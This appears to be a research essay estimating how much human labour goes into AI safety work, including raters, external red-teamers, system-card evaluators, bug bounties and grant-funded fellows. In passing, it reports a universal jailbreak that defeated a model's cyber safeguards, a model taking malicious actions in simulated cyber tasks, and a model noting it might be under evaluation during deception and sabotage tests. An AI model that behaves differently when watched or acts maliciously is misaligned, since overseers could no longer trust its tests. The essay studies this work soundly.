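Workers and their union give more direct headcounts for GlobalLogic, Google's supplier of Gemini raters. Its "super raters" numbered as many as 2,000, according to workers in the Guardian investigation that Casilli reprints. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, from spring 2025, describes its signatories as about 1,800 "Generalist Raters and Super Raters".

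The two figures are hard to reconcile because the smaller one covers two groups and the larger only one. They may refer to different dates. The letter includes a complaint about recent layoffs without warning, so 2,000 could be an earlier peak. Neither figure comes from a payroll, and workers spread over several staffing firms have no obvious way to see a full list of the workforce. Still, two rough counts of about 2,000 make a workforce of 500 or 10,000 unlikely for this part of Google's supply chain.

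The job titles affect how many of these people belong in a count of AI workers. Generalist raters had assessed Google's search results for years before GlobalLogic set up the super raters in 2023 to evaluate AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. By 2025 both groups said they worked on Google's AI, so the letter's total is usable, but a count for 2022 would need to leave out the search raters.

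In a survey run by the employees, generalist raters earned an average of $17.47 an hour, ranging from $16.00 to $19.57, and super raters averaged $21.85, ranging from $20 to $30. Wages were mostly the same across the staffing firms, which the signatories regard as possible collusion. An estimate can therefore reasonably use the same wage figures for all of the subcontractors.

These jobs are much closer to full-time than Mercor's. To illustrate the cost of staff turnover, the letter uses a salary of $36,000, which would take about 2,060 hours to earn at the generalist rate. If the 1,800 people work the same hours as the median worker in the AWU-CWA survey, about 0.75 FTE each, they add up to about 1,360 FTE. The total is roughly 1,800 FTE if they all work full-time.

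The low wages show why each vendor's estimate needs its own pay figure. At about $20 an hour, 1,360 FTE would earn $54 million a year. Converting that sum to FTE at Mercor's $90 an hour would give only 300.

A total for all of Google's raters would be larger. In The Nation, someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters estimates that there are as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. This figure is a maximum, and the article gives no method for it. Google's suppliers have also changed over time. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that thousands of workers at Appen and Accenture reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, for as little as $14 an hour. Growth at GlobalLogic after 2023 may therefore include work that moved from other vendors.

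Further layoffs followed in 2025. Outlook Business summarises a Wired report on them, which relied on dismissed workers and anonymous current employees. A headcount taken in spring would overstate the year's labour, because some of the people counted left before December.

GlobalLogic's raters and Google disagree about what the work is for. In their letter, the raters call themselves essential to the "accuracy, safety, and efficacy" of Google's AI products. Google, also quoted in Futurism, says the ratings are measurements and do not directly affect its models. Both sides have a motive for their account, since the raters were asking for better pay and Google was answering criticism of how it treats them.

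Much of this disagreement doesn't affect a count, because an hour spent marking dangerous answers qualifies even if Google uses the marks only as a measurement. The word "directly" also doesn't rule out engineers changing a model after seeing poor scores. Wired's report went further, alleging that GlobalLogic was using human raters to train Google's AI. If that is right, the raters have a stronger claim to have influenced the product, but the allegation doesn't show how many of their hours concerned harm.

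### Scale AI, Surge AI and listed vendors

Scale AI, which owns the Outlier platform, had annualised revenue of $950 million in 2024, according to Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*. No leaked documents like Mercor's are available to supply the other terms of the estimate. If Scale paid workers two-thirds of its revenue, as Mercor did, and all of that revenue came from AI developers, workers received $633 million. Outlier's top advertised rates run from $7.50 an hour for Tagalog to $180 for American doctors, so almost any average is defensible. The $633 million would pay for 21,100 FTE at $15 an hour, 10,600 at $30, or 5,300 at $60. All three figures are probably too high, because Scale also has customers outside AI development.

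Scale's public figures on its workers don't narrow the range. The company claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees, but that figure, like Mercor's five million, is closer to a count of people registered than of people working. In July 2025 Scale laid off 200 employees and 500 contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*. By "contractors" the company probably meant a smaller group with closer ties to it than everyone registered with Outlier, since a cut of 500 from that larger pool would hardly be worth announcing.

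Surge AI competes with both companies and advertises experts such as lawyers who have argued before the US Supreme Court. Forbes values it at about $24 billion, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. A valuation reflects investors' expectations of future earnings, so it cannot replace revenue in the formula.

Listed vendors such as Appen publish audited accounts, so their revenue figures are more reliable than leaked or annualised ones. But company accounts usually break revenue down by region or line of business, and readers can't tell from either breakdown whether a project involved asking raters about harm.

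### How much of the rating is safety work

The safety share is the hardest term to find, partly because vendors keep the purpose of their projects secret. One Mercor agreement let workers say only that they were providing expertise in a field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Outsiders have to infer the share from adverts, workers' accounts, instructions to raters and published datasets.

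Job adverts suggest that very little expert work is safety work. In *Investment Banking Expert*, Mercor asks bankers for standards that will become a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a model's answers. The advert mentions no safety task. Mercor has also advertised for dermatologists for a medical support tool and poets to improve a model's understanding of poetry. Its website displays tests of AI models' professional skill in law, accounting, engineering, software and banking.

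If none of 100 randomly chosen adverts mentions safety work, about 3% of all adverts could still mention it, since at that rate a sample of 100 would miss them all roughly one time in 20. Some adverts also don't make clear what the job involves, as with Rachael Sawyer's "writing analyst" job at GlobalLogic.

Dzieza's interviews with more than 30 workers support the impression that most expert work aims to make models more capable. The workers wrote rubrics and ideal answers, recorded conversations, timed speech to the millisecond and created files for imaginary companies. Some wrote "stumpers", requests designed to make a model fail. This resembles red-teaming, but the examples were tasks such as building an inventory dashboard, so they exposed failures of skill rather than safety.

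The share is unlikely to be zero, though. Project Lily's reviewers, for example, score ChatGPT's replies for sycophancy. Sacra describes people in ordinary preference training flagging unsafe, explicit or violent answers as they ranked thousands of them. Sacra says developers later began to pay doctors, lawyers and scientists for harder material in mathematics and science. The safety share of total spending may therefore have fallen as more of the money went to experts, even if the number of hours spent on safety did not fall.

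Rating instructions show that the work included harmful content, but not how often. GlobalLogic's April 2025 rules on hate speech must have applied to some tasks, but a rater could work for days without needing them. Similarly, the consent forms for sensitive material in the AWU-CWA survey give an idea of how many people might see such material, but are a poor guide to how many hours they spend on it.

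Estimates based on published datasets can be more exact, because a researcher can inspect the prompts. Nvidia filtered unsafe prompts out of HelpSteer3, its set of human preference judgements, so safety should account for almost none of the rating work behind it. Anthropic's 2022 release of human preference data included a separate portion in which workers tried to draw out harmful replies and then compared them, and nearly all the work on that portion would count as safety work. Public datasets are an unreliable guide to private ones, since a company has good reason to remove dangerous material before publishing.

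A survey could measure the share of tasks that concern harm directly, by asking workers to classify a random sample of their recent tasks. With n tasks and an observed share s, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n). If 20 of 400 tasks concerned harm, the share would be 5%, give or take 2.1 percentage points. The actual margin would be wider because tasks from the same project tend to be alike. Tasks also differ in length, so the survey would need to weight each one by the time it took.

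### Low, middle and high estimates

Until someone carries out such a survey, the share of work that is safety work has to be a judgement. For Mercor, 1% is a reasonable low estimate, since adverts and workers' accounts suggest that safety tasks are rare. The high estimate of 15% is about the share if every worker filled in a form with seven equally demanding questions, one of them about harm. The middle estimate of 5% is not based on any measurement.

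The estimate uses higher shares for GlobalLogic's raters (5%, 15% and 30%) because they judge general chatbot answers and some have described regular work on sensitive content. The share would reach 30% if, for example, three raters in ten worked on harm full time.

| Workforce | Total FTE | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, first half of 2026, at $90 an hour | 4,140 | 41 | 207 | 621 |
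| Mercor, first half of 2026, at $45 an hour | 8,280 | 83 | 414 | 1,242 |
| GlobalLogic, spring 2025, 1,800 people at 0.75 FTE | 1,360 | 68 | 204 | 408 |

At $90 an hour, Mercor had about three times GlobalLogic's labour, but the middle estimates of their safety work are nearly the same. Mercor's estimate ranges from 41 to 1,242 safety FTE, a factor of 30. The safety share accounts for a factor of 15 and the hourly rate for a factor of two, so better evidence about what raters do would improve the estimate far more than another leaked revenue figure.

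All these numbers use the broad definition. The middle definition leaves out mixed assignments, so it could give much smaller numbers for both vendors, perhaps close to zero for Mercor if the harm questions always appear alongside other questions.

### When models do the rating

Models have always done some of the scoring in preference training, because the reward model scores far more answers than people read. In 2022 Anthropic extended this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compared answers for harmfulness against written principles, while people still compared them for helpfulness. The harmfulness ratings, which are the most relevant to safety, were therefore among the first that Anthropic moved from people to a model.

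Rubrics can similarly reduce human labour. A banker may spend hours writing the criteria for a good financial analysis, and a developer can then have a model apply them to thousands of answers. Another method uses reinforcement learning environments, simulated software in which a model practises a task and learns from whether it succeeds. According to the Chinese summary of The Information's report, some researchers think such environments could replace human feedback in certain settings. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds them, in July 2026, but maintained that complex fields such as law still need human experts.

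The human labour in a task can also shrink. A retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed had her time limit per task cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. To keep up, she secretly asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompts harder for a model. The vendor would record three and a half hours of human work, although part of the thinking came from AI and she did some of the work with the timer off.

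A count of hours measures human labour, so it can fall while the amount of safety testing rises. Suppose raters spend 100,000 hours a year checking answers for harm, and a developer then doubles the number of checks and gives 90% of them to a model. If raters do the remaining 10% at the same speed as before, their hours fall by 80% to 20,000, even though twice as many answers are checked. Someone using hours to judge the developer's effort on safety would wrongly conclude that it had fallen.

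So far, automation has not reduced total spending on raters at Mercor, where daily payouts rose from $1.5 million in late 2025 to more than $4 million by August 2026. The cuts at GlobalLogic and Scale AI don't show that models replaced people either. Scale's chief executive blamed its cuts on expanding too quickly, and the GlobalLogic workers were in a dispute over pay.

Mercor nevertheless expects the link between its revenue and its workers' hours to weaken. It forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, and expects less than a third of its 2030 revenue to come from foundation-model companies. These projections are for investors, so the company has reason to be optimistic. If they prove correct, at most 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2030 would come from developers and go to workers, compared with 61 cents in the first half of 2026. Applying the 2026 fractions to 2030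 revenue would then overstate the hours at least fourfold.

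## Counting outside red-teamers and evaluators from published records

System cards are a better guide than revenue to the labour of outside red-teamers and evaluators, because these groups mostly supply findings rather than hours of work. Evaluators often publish their own accounts of the same tests. For each release, a researcher can record which outside organisations took part, how many testers they used, how long they spent, who paid them and what they tested.

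### What a system card records

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 after several outside organisations had tested it. The table lists the main entries for outside help in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A blank means OpenAI gives no figure.

| Outside party | Work | People | Time | Paid by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task or sabotage safety research, and how well people could follow its reasoning | | | |
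| Apollo Research | Tested for deception and sabotage | | 3 days | |
| SecureBio | Tested biological capabilities and safeguards | | | |
| Irregular | Tested ability to carry out cyberattacks | | | |
| Gray Swan | Tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads | | | |
| Four unnamed red-teaming organisations | Tried to get past the safeguards | | | |
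| Workshop of scientists and biosecurity specialists | Helped define biological threats and choose tests | 25 | 2 days | |
| Surveyed experts | Advised on thresholds for three biological tests | 14 | | |

Only the workshop has both a headcount and a duration. OpenAI held it to prepare for future models that might reach its Critical threshold for biological risk, not to test Astra.

Because the last column is empty, it is unclear which definition most of these tests meet. Most concern severe risks, so they would meet the narrow definition if OpenAI paid for them and the middle one if it only provided access. Under the coding rule, unclear cases get the code that meets fewer definitions, so Astra has no confirmed narrow entries. This is almost certainly too strict for the four red-teaming organisations, which are private and have worked with OpenAI on several launches. An estimator should therefore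 also report the narrow figure that would result if OpenAI paid them.

Outside testing does not always have its own chapter in a system card. Anthropic lists external red-teaming and a live bug bounty under prompt injection in the contents of one card, and an external red-teaming benchmark under the same heading in another. Someone who looked only for a heading such as "external evaluations" could miss all three.

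### Converting days and hours

The workshop is simple to convert, assuming that everyone attended for two eight-hour days:

25 people × 2 days × 8 hours = 400 hours

400 hours ÷ 2,000 = 0.2 FTE

Because the workshop concerned future models, these hours belong in OpenAI's yearly total rather than in the cost of testing Astra.

Apollo's three days are harder to use because OpenAI does not give the size of the team. One tester working eight hours a day would account for 24 hours, or 0.012 FTE, and ten testers for 0.12 FTE. The three days also cover only the testing, and Apollo's staff presumably also spent time preparing the tests and analysing the results.

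The number of test runs doesn't show how much human work went into an evaluation. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra completed 10,000 ordinary runs and 20,000 control runs. At one minute each, reading them all would take 500 hours, so software must have done most of the checking. A tenfold increase in runs might add very little human work.

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that AISI needed six hours of expert red-teaming to develop a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many prohibited requests. The jailbreak defeated the model's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. Six hours is 0.003 FTE if one expert did the work, or three times that if three people worked together for the full six hours. Both figures cover only the successful attack, not the rest of AISI's testing.

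Other figures in hours don't measure testers' time. AISI also had GPT-5.5 attempt a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The 20 hours measure the task's difficulty, so multiplying them by the ten attempts would wrongly add 200 hours to the count.

Counting computing time as labor would cause an even larger error. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, here expressed in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. Dividing 700,000 by 2,000 would give 350 FTE, although these hours are machine time. For Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours, but that figure covers only running the model under attack in one portion of the automated testing, so it doesn't show that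 OpenAI tested Astra less.

If Apollo's three days and AISI's six hours each involved one person, the recorded time across the two OpenAI releases, including the workshop, is 430 hours, or about 0.2 FTE. This is a minimum, and probably far below the true figure, because most of the outside organisations have no recorded time.

### Repeated and missing names

The same few evaluators work for several developers. VentureBeat lists the outside partners named in the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three OpenAI releases: GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, and o1. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and AISI appear in all four lists. The lists contain 17 mentions but only seven names, and two of those names belong to the same American government body, the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Adding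 up the mentions would therefore give 17 organisations instead of six.

When one firm tests several models, the risk of double counting depends on the unit. If the same ten people at Irregular tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, they count as ten people in a yearly headcount, not 30. Their hours testing each model should be added together, but the hours spent building a set of tests should be counted once, however many models it is later used to test. Irregular used the same three test suites for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, including FrontierCyber, which has 226 challenges involving real software and hardware.

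Rival developers' models can also be given the same tests. Gray Swan measured Astra's resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 "arenas". Anthropic also reports a result for its Mythos 5 model on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. If both models were tested with attacks from the same collection, an industry total should include the labour of writing them only once.

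Evaluators' publications help complete the record, but they often describe engagements that the developer has already reported. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the model refuses 66% of high-risk biological requests and answers 99% of safe ones. OpenAI gives 66.2% and 99% for the same model in a comparison with Astra. The matching results show that both documents refer to the same test, so an estimator should merge them into one record.

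Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly confirms that the firm worked with OpenAI. Its work with Meta and Google became public when each company named the firm as its testing partner in connection with a test incident in 2026. News reports and incident statements are therefore worth searching along with system cards. Because Irregular worked with all three companies, its whole staff cannot be attributed to OpenAI.

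Unnamed vendors, by contrast, may be counted twice. OpenAI does not identify the four private organisations that tried to jailbreak Astra, or the outside red-teamers in its campaigns against GPT-5.5's biological and cyber safeguards. The same firms may have tested both. Some of the four may also be organisations that OpenAI names elsewhere in the Astra card, so the five named evaluators and the four unnamed ones make at most nine organisations.

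Counts of people can also include the same person more than once. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on thresholds for three new biological tests and mentions the survey separately for each test. If the panel was the same each time, adding the mentions would turn 14 people into 42. An earlier survey of 20 experts also appears twice. SecureBio recruited 36 virologists to measure how well humans answer its questions, and groups of 19 and 12 scientists served the same purpose for two other tests.

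Adding up every mention, including the 25 people at the workshop, gives 174 people. Counting each survey once reduces the total to 126, though some specialists may still be counted twice. More importantly, these people set thresholds, provided human scores for comparison or discussed future threats. The card doesn't give the number of outsiders who actually tested Astra.

Developers sometimes publish the number of early-access partners, which is larger but even less relevant. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5. A partner may be a company rather than a person, and feedback on how well the model writes code is not safety work.

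### A range for one release

Because the records give so few figures for hours worked, an estimate for a release such as Astra needs assumptions about team size and time. The following calculation uses nine organisations and 40-hour weeks, and includes time spent on preparation and reporting.

| Assumption for each organisation | Total hours | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Low: 2 people for 3 days | 432 | 0.2 |
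| Middle: 5 people for 3 weeks | 5,400 | 2.7 |
| High: 20 people for 6 weeks | 43,200 | 21.6 |

The low case assumes that everyone's testing period was as short as Apollo's. The high case would require 180 people, which seems a lot for testing one model. None of the three cases is based on a published staffing record, and the middle case is a guess at what a small specialist team would need.

The estimates span a hundredfold range, but they still allow a rough comparison with raters. At the middle figure, a developer with four such releases a year would use about 11 FTE of outside testing. The middle estimate for safety work by Google's raters at GlobalLogic is 204 FTE. Testing is therefore likely to be a small part of a broad total, but it could make up most of a middle total, which excludes ordinary rating that includes a few questions about harm.

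### Bug bounties

Bug-bounty programmes publish payments more readily than hours. Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* reports that the company awarded more than $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, an average of about $24,000 each. This total probably includes rewards for flaws in Google's ordinary software. Although it appears on a page about AI, directly after a sentence about vulnerabilities in generative AI products, Google describes the recipients as people who contributed to the safety and security of "our products", without restricting this to AI.

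Google does not give a separate amount for AI on that page. If it did, rewards for ordinary security flaws would still have to be subtracted, because they do not count as safety work.

The estimated number of researchers could vary greatly with the share of the $17 million that rewarded reports of harmful model behaviour. A 5% share would be $850,000, or about 35 researchers at the average award, while a 50% share would be $8.5 million, or about 350 researchers. Both headcounts are only illustrations, because a few very large prizes would make the average misleading.

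To include the hunters who found nothing, an estimator can use:

hours = number of winners ÷ fraction of hunters who win × average hours per hunter

Suppose one hunter in ten wins a reward and each spends 40 hours on the search. Then 35 winners would mean 350 hunters, 14,000 hours and 7 FTE, and 350 winners would mean 70 FTE. The success rate and the 40 hours are invented, but an organiser could replace them with figures from its own registration records and a short survey.

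Prize money is a particularly bad measure of hours when only one person can win the main award. Failure First describes an OpenAI bounty from April 2026 that offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak, with smaller awards for partial success at the company's discretion. If 100 people each spent 20 hours on it, the total would be 2,000 hours, or one FTE, but dividing $25,000 by Mercor's rate of $90 an hour would give only 278 hours.

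Failure First praises this bounty as open to outside audit and contrasts it with vague public requests for reports. But participants had to keep all their prompts, findings and communications confidential. An outsider can check the rules and the prize, but not how many people took part or how long they worked.

### Who does the red-teaming

System cards cover only part of the red-teaming workforce. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) divides this workforce into hired professionals, contractors at outsourcing firms, gig workers and volunteers, and compares them by how they are paid, what expertise they need and how closely they are tied to the organiser.

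Developers hire professionals, such as security analysts and doctors, for their specialist knowledge. Contractors and gig workers have much the same working arrangements as raters, and gig workers often start with little expertise. Volunteers may be ordinary users or members of communities that a system could harm, and have only an informal tie to the organiser.

This essay about automation gives no numbers for any of the four groups. It draws on the researchers' earlier surveys and interviews with content moderators, who identify and remove harmful material from online platforms. The comparison helps explain red-teaming, but moderators' answers cannot establish what proportion of red-teamers are employees, contractors or volunteers. Measuring that would require asking a sample of red-teamers who pays them.

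The four groups nonetheless show that a search of system cards is likely to miss red-teamers whom the cards do not identify. Named evaluation firms and invited specialists are mostly hired professionals. OpenAI also tested Astra on difficult requests that came partly from human red-teaming, but it did not say who wrote them. The writers could have been employees, outsourced contractors or gig workers.

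Some of the missing people may already be in the estimate for rating vendors. For example, a worker who did "adversarial probing" on Outlier was paid out of Scale AI's revenue. A separate figure for gig workers who red-team would count those hours twice unless the estimator first subtracted them from the vendor's total.

Automation makes it even harder to infer labour from the amount of testing. Zhang and colleagues agree with its supporters that software can test more models at lower cost and spare people from disturbing material. But they think it should support human testers, because some harms depend on local context and on judgement that people develop through experience. They point out that automated moderation can wrongly flag acceptable posts, which moderators then have to review. Automated red-teaming could create similar work if people have to check thousands of supposed failures.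 The private organisations that tested Astra used both people and software, so the number of attacks they made would be a poor guide to their staff hours.

### Checking claims and adding capacity

A developer may bring in outsiders to examine its conclusions or to do work its own staff cannot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI models, distinguishes three functions of outside testing in a report on its members' practices.

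It calls the first of them confirmation. Outsiders may repeat the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine whether the results support the company's decision. For example, a biologist might ask whether a test of laboratory knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon. Outsiders who repeat a test may find scoring errors, and those who review the reasoning may find that the company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

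Outsiders can also strengthen the evidence by using their own methods, a function the Forum calls robustness. Its examples include METR's tests of autonomous AI research and Apollo's tests for scheming, which means covertly working against the people in charge. The Forum also includes adversarial testing in this category. Outside attackers may find a weakness because they think differently from the developer's staff.

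Supplementation adds expertise or staff. A developer might ask biosecurity specialists to design a test for its internal use, or bring in extra testers during a busy period before a launch. The Forum notes that this gives developers access to specialists without maintaining large permanent teams for every risk.

Only supplementation clearly replaces in-house labour. If an outside virologist did not write the test, the developer would have to hire a virologist, train someone or do without. Confirmation is different because its value depends on the checker not having done the original work, so the developer could not get it by adding people to its testing team.

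Robustness lies between the two. The Forum accepts that a developer's own staff can carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the main testing team, and developers also attack their own models, so some outside work could replace work by employees. In general, though, the Forum insists that outside assessments complement internal safety processes rather than replace them. Its members are the companies that commission the assessments, so they have an interest in how the arrangement is seen, but the distinction between complementing and replacing internal work is useful for a count.

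One organisation can serve more than one function. SecureBio supplied 322 virology questions that OpenAI used in its own assessment of Astra, which counts as supplementation. SecureBio also ran separate tests on the model, which fit better under robustness. Estimators should therefore classify each task rather than each organisation.

The four unnamed red-teaming organisations are the hardest case. By the Forum's definitions, their attacks on Astra's safeguards are robustness work. They had worked on earlier OpenAI models, knew the company's policies and could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. OpenAI also had a process for fixing the weaknesses they reported. They probably did some work that a larger internal red team would have done.

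In the middle case above, the four organisations contribute 600 hours each, for a total of 2,400 hours or 1.2 FTE. Outside testers replaced at least 1.2 FTE of internal labour if this work counts as added capacity, and none if it counts only as an independent challenge. The total amount of outside work is 2.7 FTE either way. A comparison with in-house teams should show both replacement figures, since the first is an estimate of how many employees a developer may have avoided hiring.

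### How independent the evaluators are

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access as well as fees. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's public account. In return, METR received access that ordinary customers do not get, including to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version that OpenAI calls "railfree".

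Such terms have a reasonable justification. An evaluator who can inspect a model's reasoning or test the model without safeguards may learn things that would help an attacker or a competitor. Without a promise of confidentiality, a developer would probably offer less access, and the test would be weaker. METR also disclosed the conditions, so readers can take them into account.

The objection is that readers cannot see what a developer has removed or discouraged. A company's power to approve a report could affect the report even if the company never uses it, because evaluators may avoid wording they expect the company to reject. The METR note shows that OpenAI had this power, but not that the power changed any finding.

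Developers publish some unwelcome results. The Astra card includes AISI's finding that the model carried out malicious actions in simulated cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI disclosed AISI's successful jailbreak of GPT-5.5. These examples are weak evidence about how often developers withhold criticism, since outsiders see only what developers decide to publish.

A developer that controls an evaluator's time and access can limit a test without editing the report. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. For both reasons, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. Apollo also had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 when comparing how often Astra mentioned being tested. After OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards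 in response to AISI's jailbreak, a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's fees avoids financial dependence but still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. SecureBio ends its report on GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI's team and looking forward to more work with AI companies. The thanks are a reminder that early access depends on a continuing relationship, though they aren't evidence of bias. Government institutes are publicly funded but face the same problem when testing is voluntary.

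In September 2026, AI developers promised a closer arrangement with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could see how staff make decisions and would not have to fit their work into a few days before a launch. But they could come to rely on the goodwill of the people they assess. Their independence would depend on terms such as who pays them, who can dismiss them, what they can inspect, and whether they can publish without the company's approval.

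Embedded evaluators would be much easier to count than visiting ones. One person working full time for a year is one FTE, the same labour as 83 three-day assignments for a single tester. Embedded evaluators who became fully integrated into the developer's projects would fit the OECD's category of external research staff. But if they mainly check the company's claims, their hours should not count as a replacement for its own safety team. An embedded evaluator working on severe risks would meet the narrow definition if the developer paid, but only the middle definition if a foundation paid.

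## Converting grants and fellowships into researcher-years

Grant-funded researchers seldom appear in system cards, but their funders usually announce how much money they are giving. An estimator can convert that money into researcher-years, each equal to one researcher's full-time work for a year:

researcher-years = money awarded × share spent on people ÷ full yearly cost of a researcher

average FTE = researcher-years ÷ length of the grant in years

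A researcher's full yearly cost is salary, benefits and overheads (a university's charges for administration and buildings). Suppose a funder awards $10 million over two years and the recipients spend all of it on people. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, the grant pays for about 67 researcher-years, or about 33 FTE in each of the two years. At $250,000 a year, it pays for 40 researcher-years, or 20 FTE.

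### Compute, overheads and part-time posts

Recipients rarely spend all the money on people, because experiments on AI models need computing power that can cost as much as the researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a call for research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans, offered graduate students $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs.

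The Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to work on safety for a few months, divides its money similarly. Anthropic offers fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute. Over a full year, that would be $200,200 for the stipend and $180,000 for compute, so the stipend makes up 53% of the total. In the pilot, Anthropic offered $2,100 a week and budgeted about $10,000 a month per fellow for research costs, so the stipend made up 48%.

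It is therefore reasonable to assume that half the funding for experimental work is spent on people. The $10 million example then falls to 33 researcher-years at the lower cost and 20 at the higher one, or 17 and 10 FTE. The share spent on people is probably much higher for mathematicians and economists, who may need little computing.

Overheads are easy to misread because universities often quote them as a percentage of the research costs, not of the whole grant. A 50% rate adds $50 to every $100 of research, so the university keeps a third of the total. If the $150,000 yearly cost already includes overheads, subtracting them from the grant as well would count them twice and make the result too low.

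Amazon's Nova AI Challenge offers a check on the yearly cost. Ten university teams either build AI coding assistants or try to break the software that the assistants write. Amazon gives each team's university $250,000, of which the university may keep up to 35% for administration. Amazon intends the money to support two full-time students during the competition, from February to September 2026, and one month of a faculty adviser's salary.

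(2 students × 8 months) + (1 adviser × 1 month) = 17 months, or 1.42 researcher-years

$250,000 ÷ 1.42 = about $176,000 per researcher-year

The result includes overheads and is closer to $150,000 than to $250,000, as expected, since most of the researchers are students. It is slightly higher than the cost of labour because teams also use the grant to travel to an opening boot camp.

At one month each, the ten advisers contribute only 0.83 researcher-years. Some professors also hold several grants at once, so a list of grant holders can include the same person more than once.

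### Money announced and money paid

A grant can be announced long before the work it funds takes place. OpenAI introduced its Fast Grants in 2023 and closed applications on 18 February 2024, but *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (University of Oxford, 2024) did not appear until that November. Spreading the $10 million evenly over 2024 and 2025 would probably place much of the work too early.

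Some of the money may remain unspent for years. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropic donors set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million, named its second group of recipients in December 2025 and still had money left. Amazon pays its team grants in instalments and can withhold the rest if a team drops out. The safest figure is therefore the amount a recipient received in a given year. If that figure is unavailable, an estimator should at least count researcher-years only from the date the funder named the recipients.

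Announced totals can also cover much more than grants. The Czech Technical University (2025), whose team took part in the first Nova challenge, put Amazon's total investment at more than $5 million. The ten team grants came to $2.5 million and the prizes to another $700,000. The rest presumably covered cloud credits and the cost of running the event. Converting the full $5 million into researcher-years would double the estimated labour. The prizes should also be excluded, because they reward students for hours that the grants already support.

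### The main programmes

OpenAI ran the Fast Grants with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Grants ranged from $100,000 to $2 million, so the $10 million could have paid for between five and 100 grants. Outsiders can identify some recipients through university news pages. For example, Oxford's engineering department announced one award and put the acceptance rate below 2%, and the University of Virginia announced an OpenAI grant to Yu Meng, a computer scientist. This search will favour universities that publicise their awards and miss individuals without a press office.

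A count of fellows is more useful than a budget because fellows' hours are fairly predictable. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship programme since early 2025. In most cohorts, fellows work 40 hours a week for four months, or about 17.3 weeks.

200 fellows × 17.3 weeks × 40 hours = 138,400 hours, or 69 researcher-years

The six-month pilot, planned for 10 to 15 fellows, would raise the total by only about two researcher-years. The first cohort was due to start in March 2025, and the cohort that started in July 2026 should finish around November. If the 200 fellows include everyone between those dates, the programme has supplied an average of about 41 FTE over 20 months.

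Some of the fellows' work may not be safety work. USC Viterbi (2026), an engineering school advertising the January 2027 cohort to its students, lists separate tracks for safety, security, reinforcement learning, computing performance, and economics and policy. To work out the safety share, an estimator would need the number of fellows in each track. Counting only fellows who have published would miss many of them, since only a little over 65% have published work from their fellowship.

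OpenAI began its Safety Fellowship on 14 September 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as a pilot that provides a stipend, compute and mentors until 5 February 2027, but does not give the number of fellows. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for the whole period would contribute about 0.41 researcher-years, three-quarters of it in 2026. A hypothetical cohort of 20 such fellows would contribute about eight researcher-years.

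Pooled funds are harder to attribute. The AI Safety Fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and donors such as the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients that together received more than $5 million but doesn't break the sum down by donor, so an estimator cannot tell how much of any one project a developer paid for. Two of the recipients, Apollo Research and SecureBio, also tested GPT-6 Astra, so an estimator could count some of their employees twice.

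The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as their makers intend. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced that it would contribute $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to a fund of more than £27 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the backers without amounts. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the money, equivalent to 12 of the 60 projects, although its contribution isn't assigned to specific projects.

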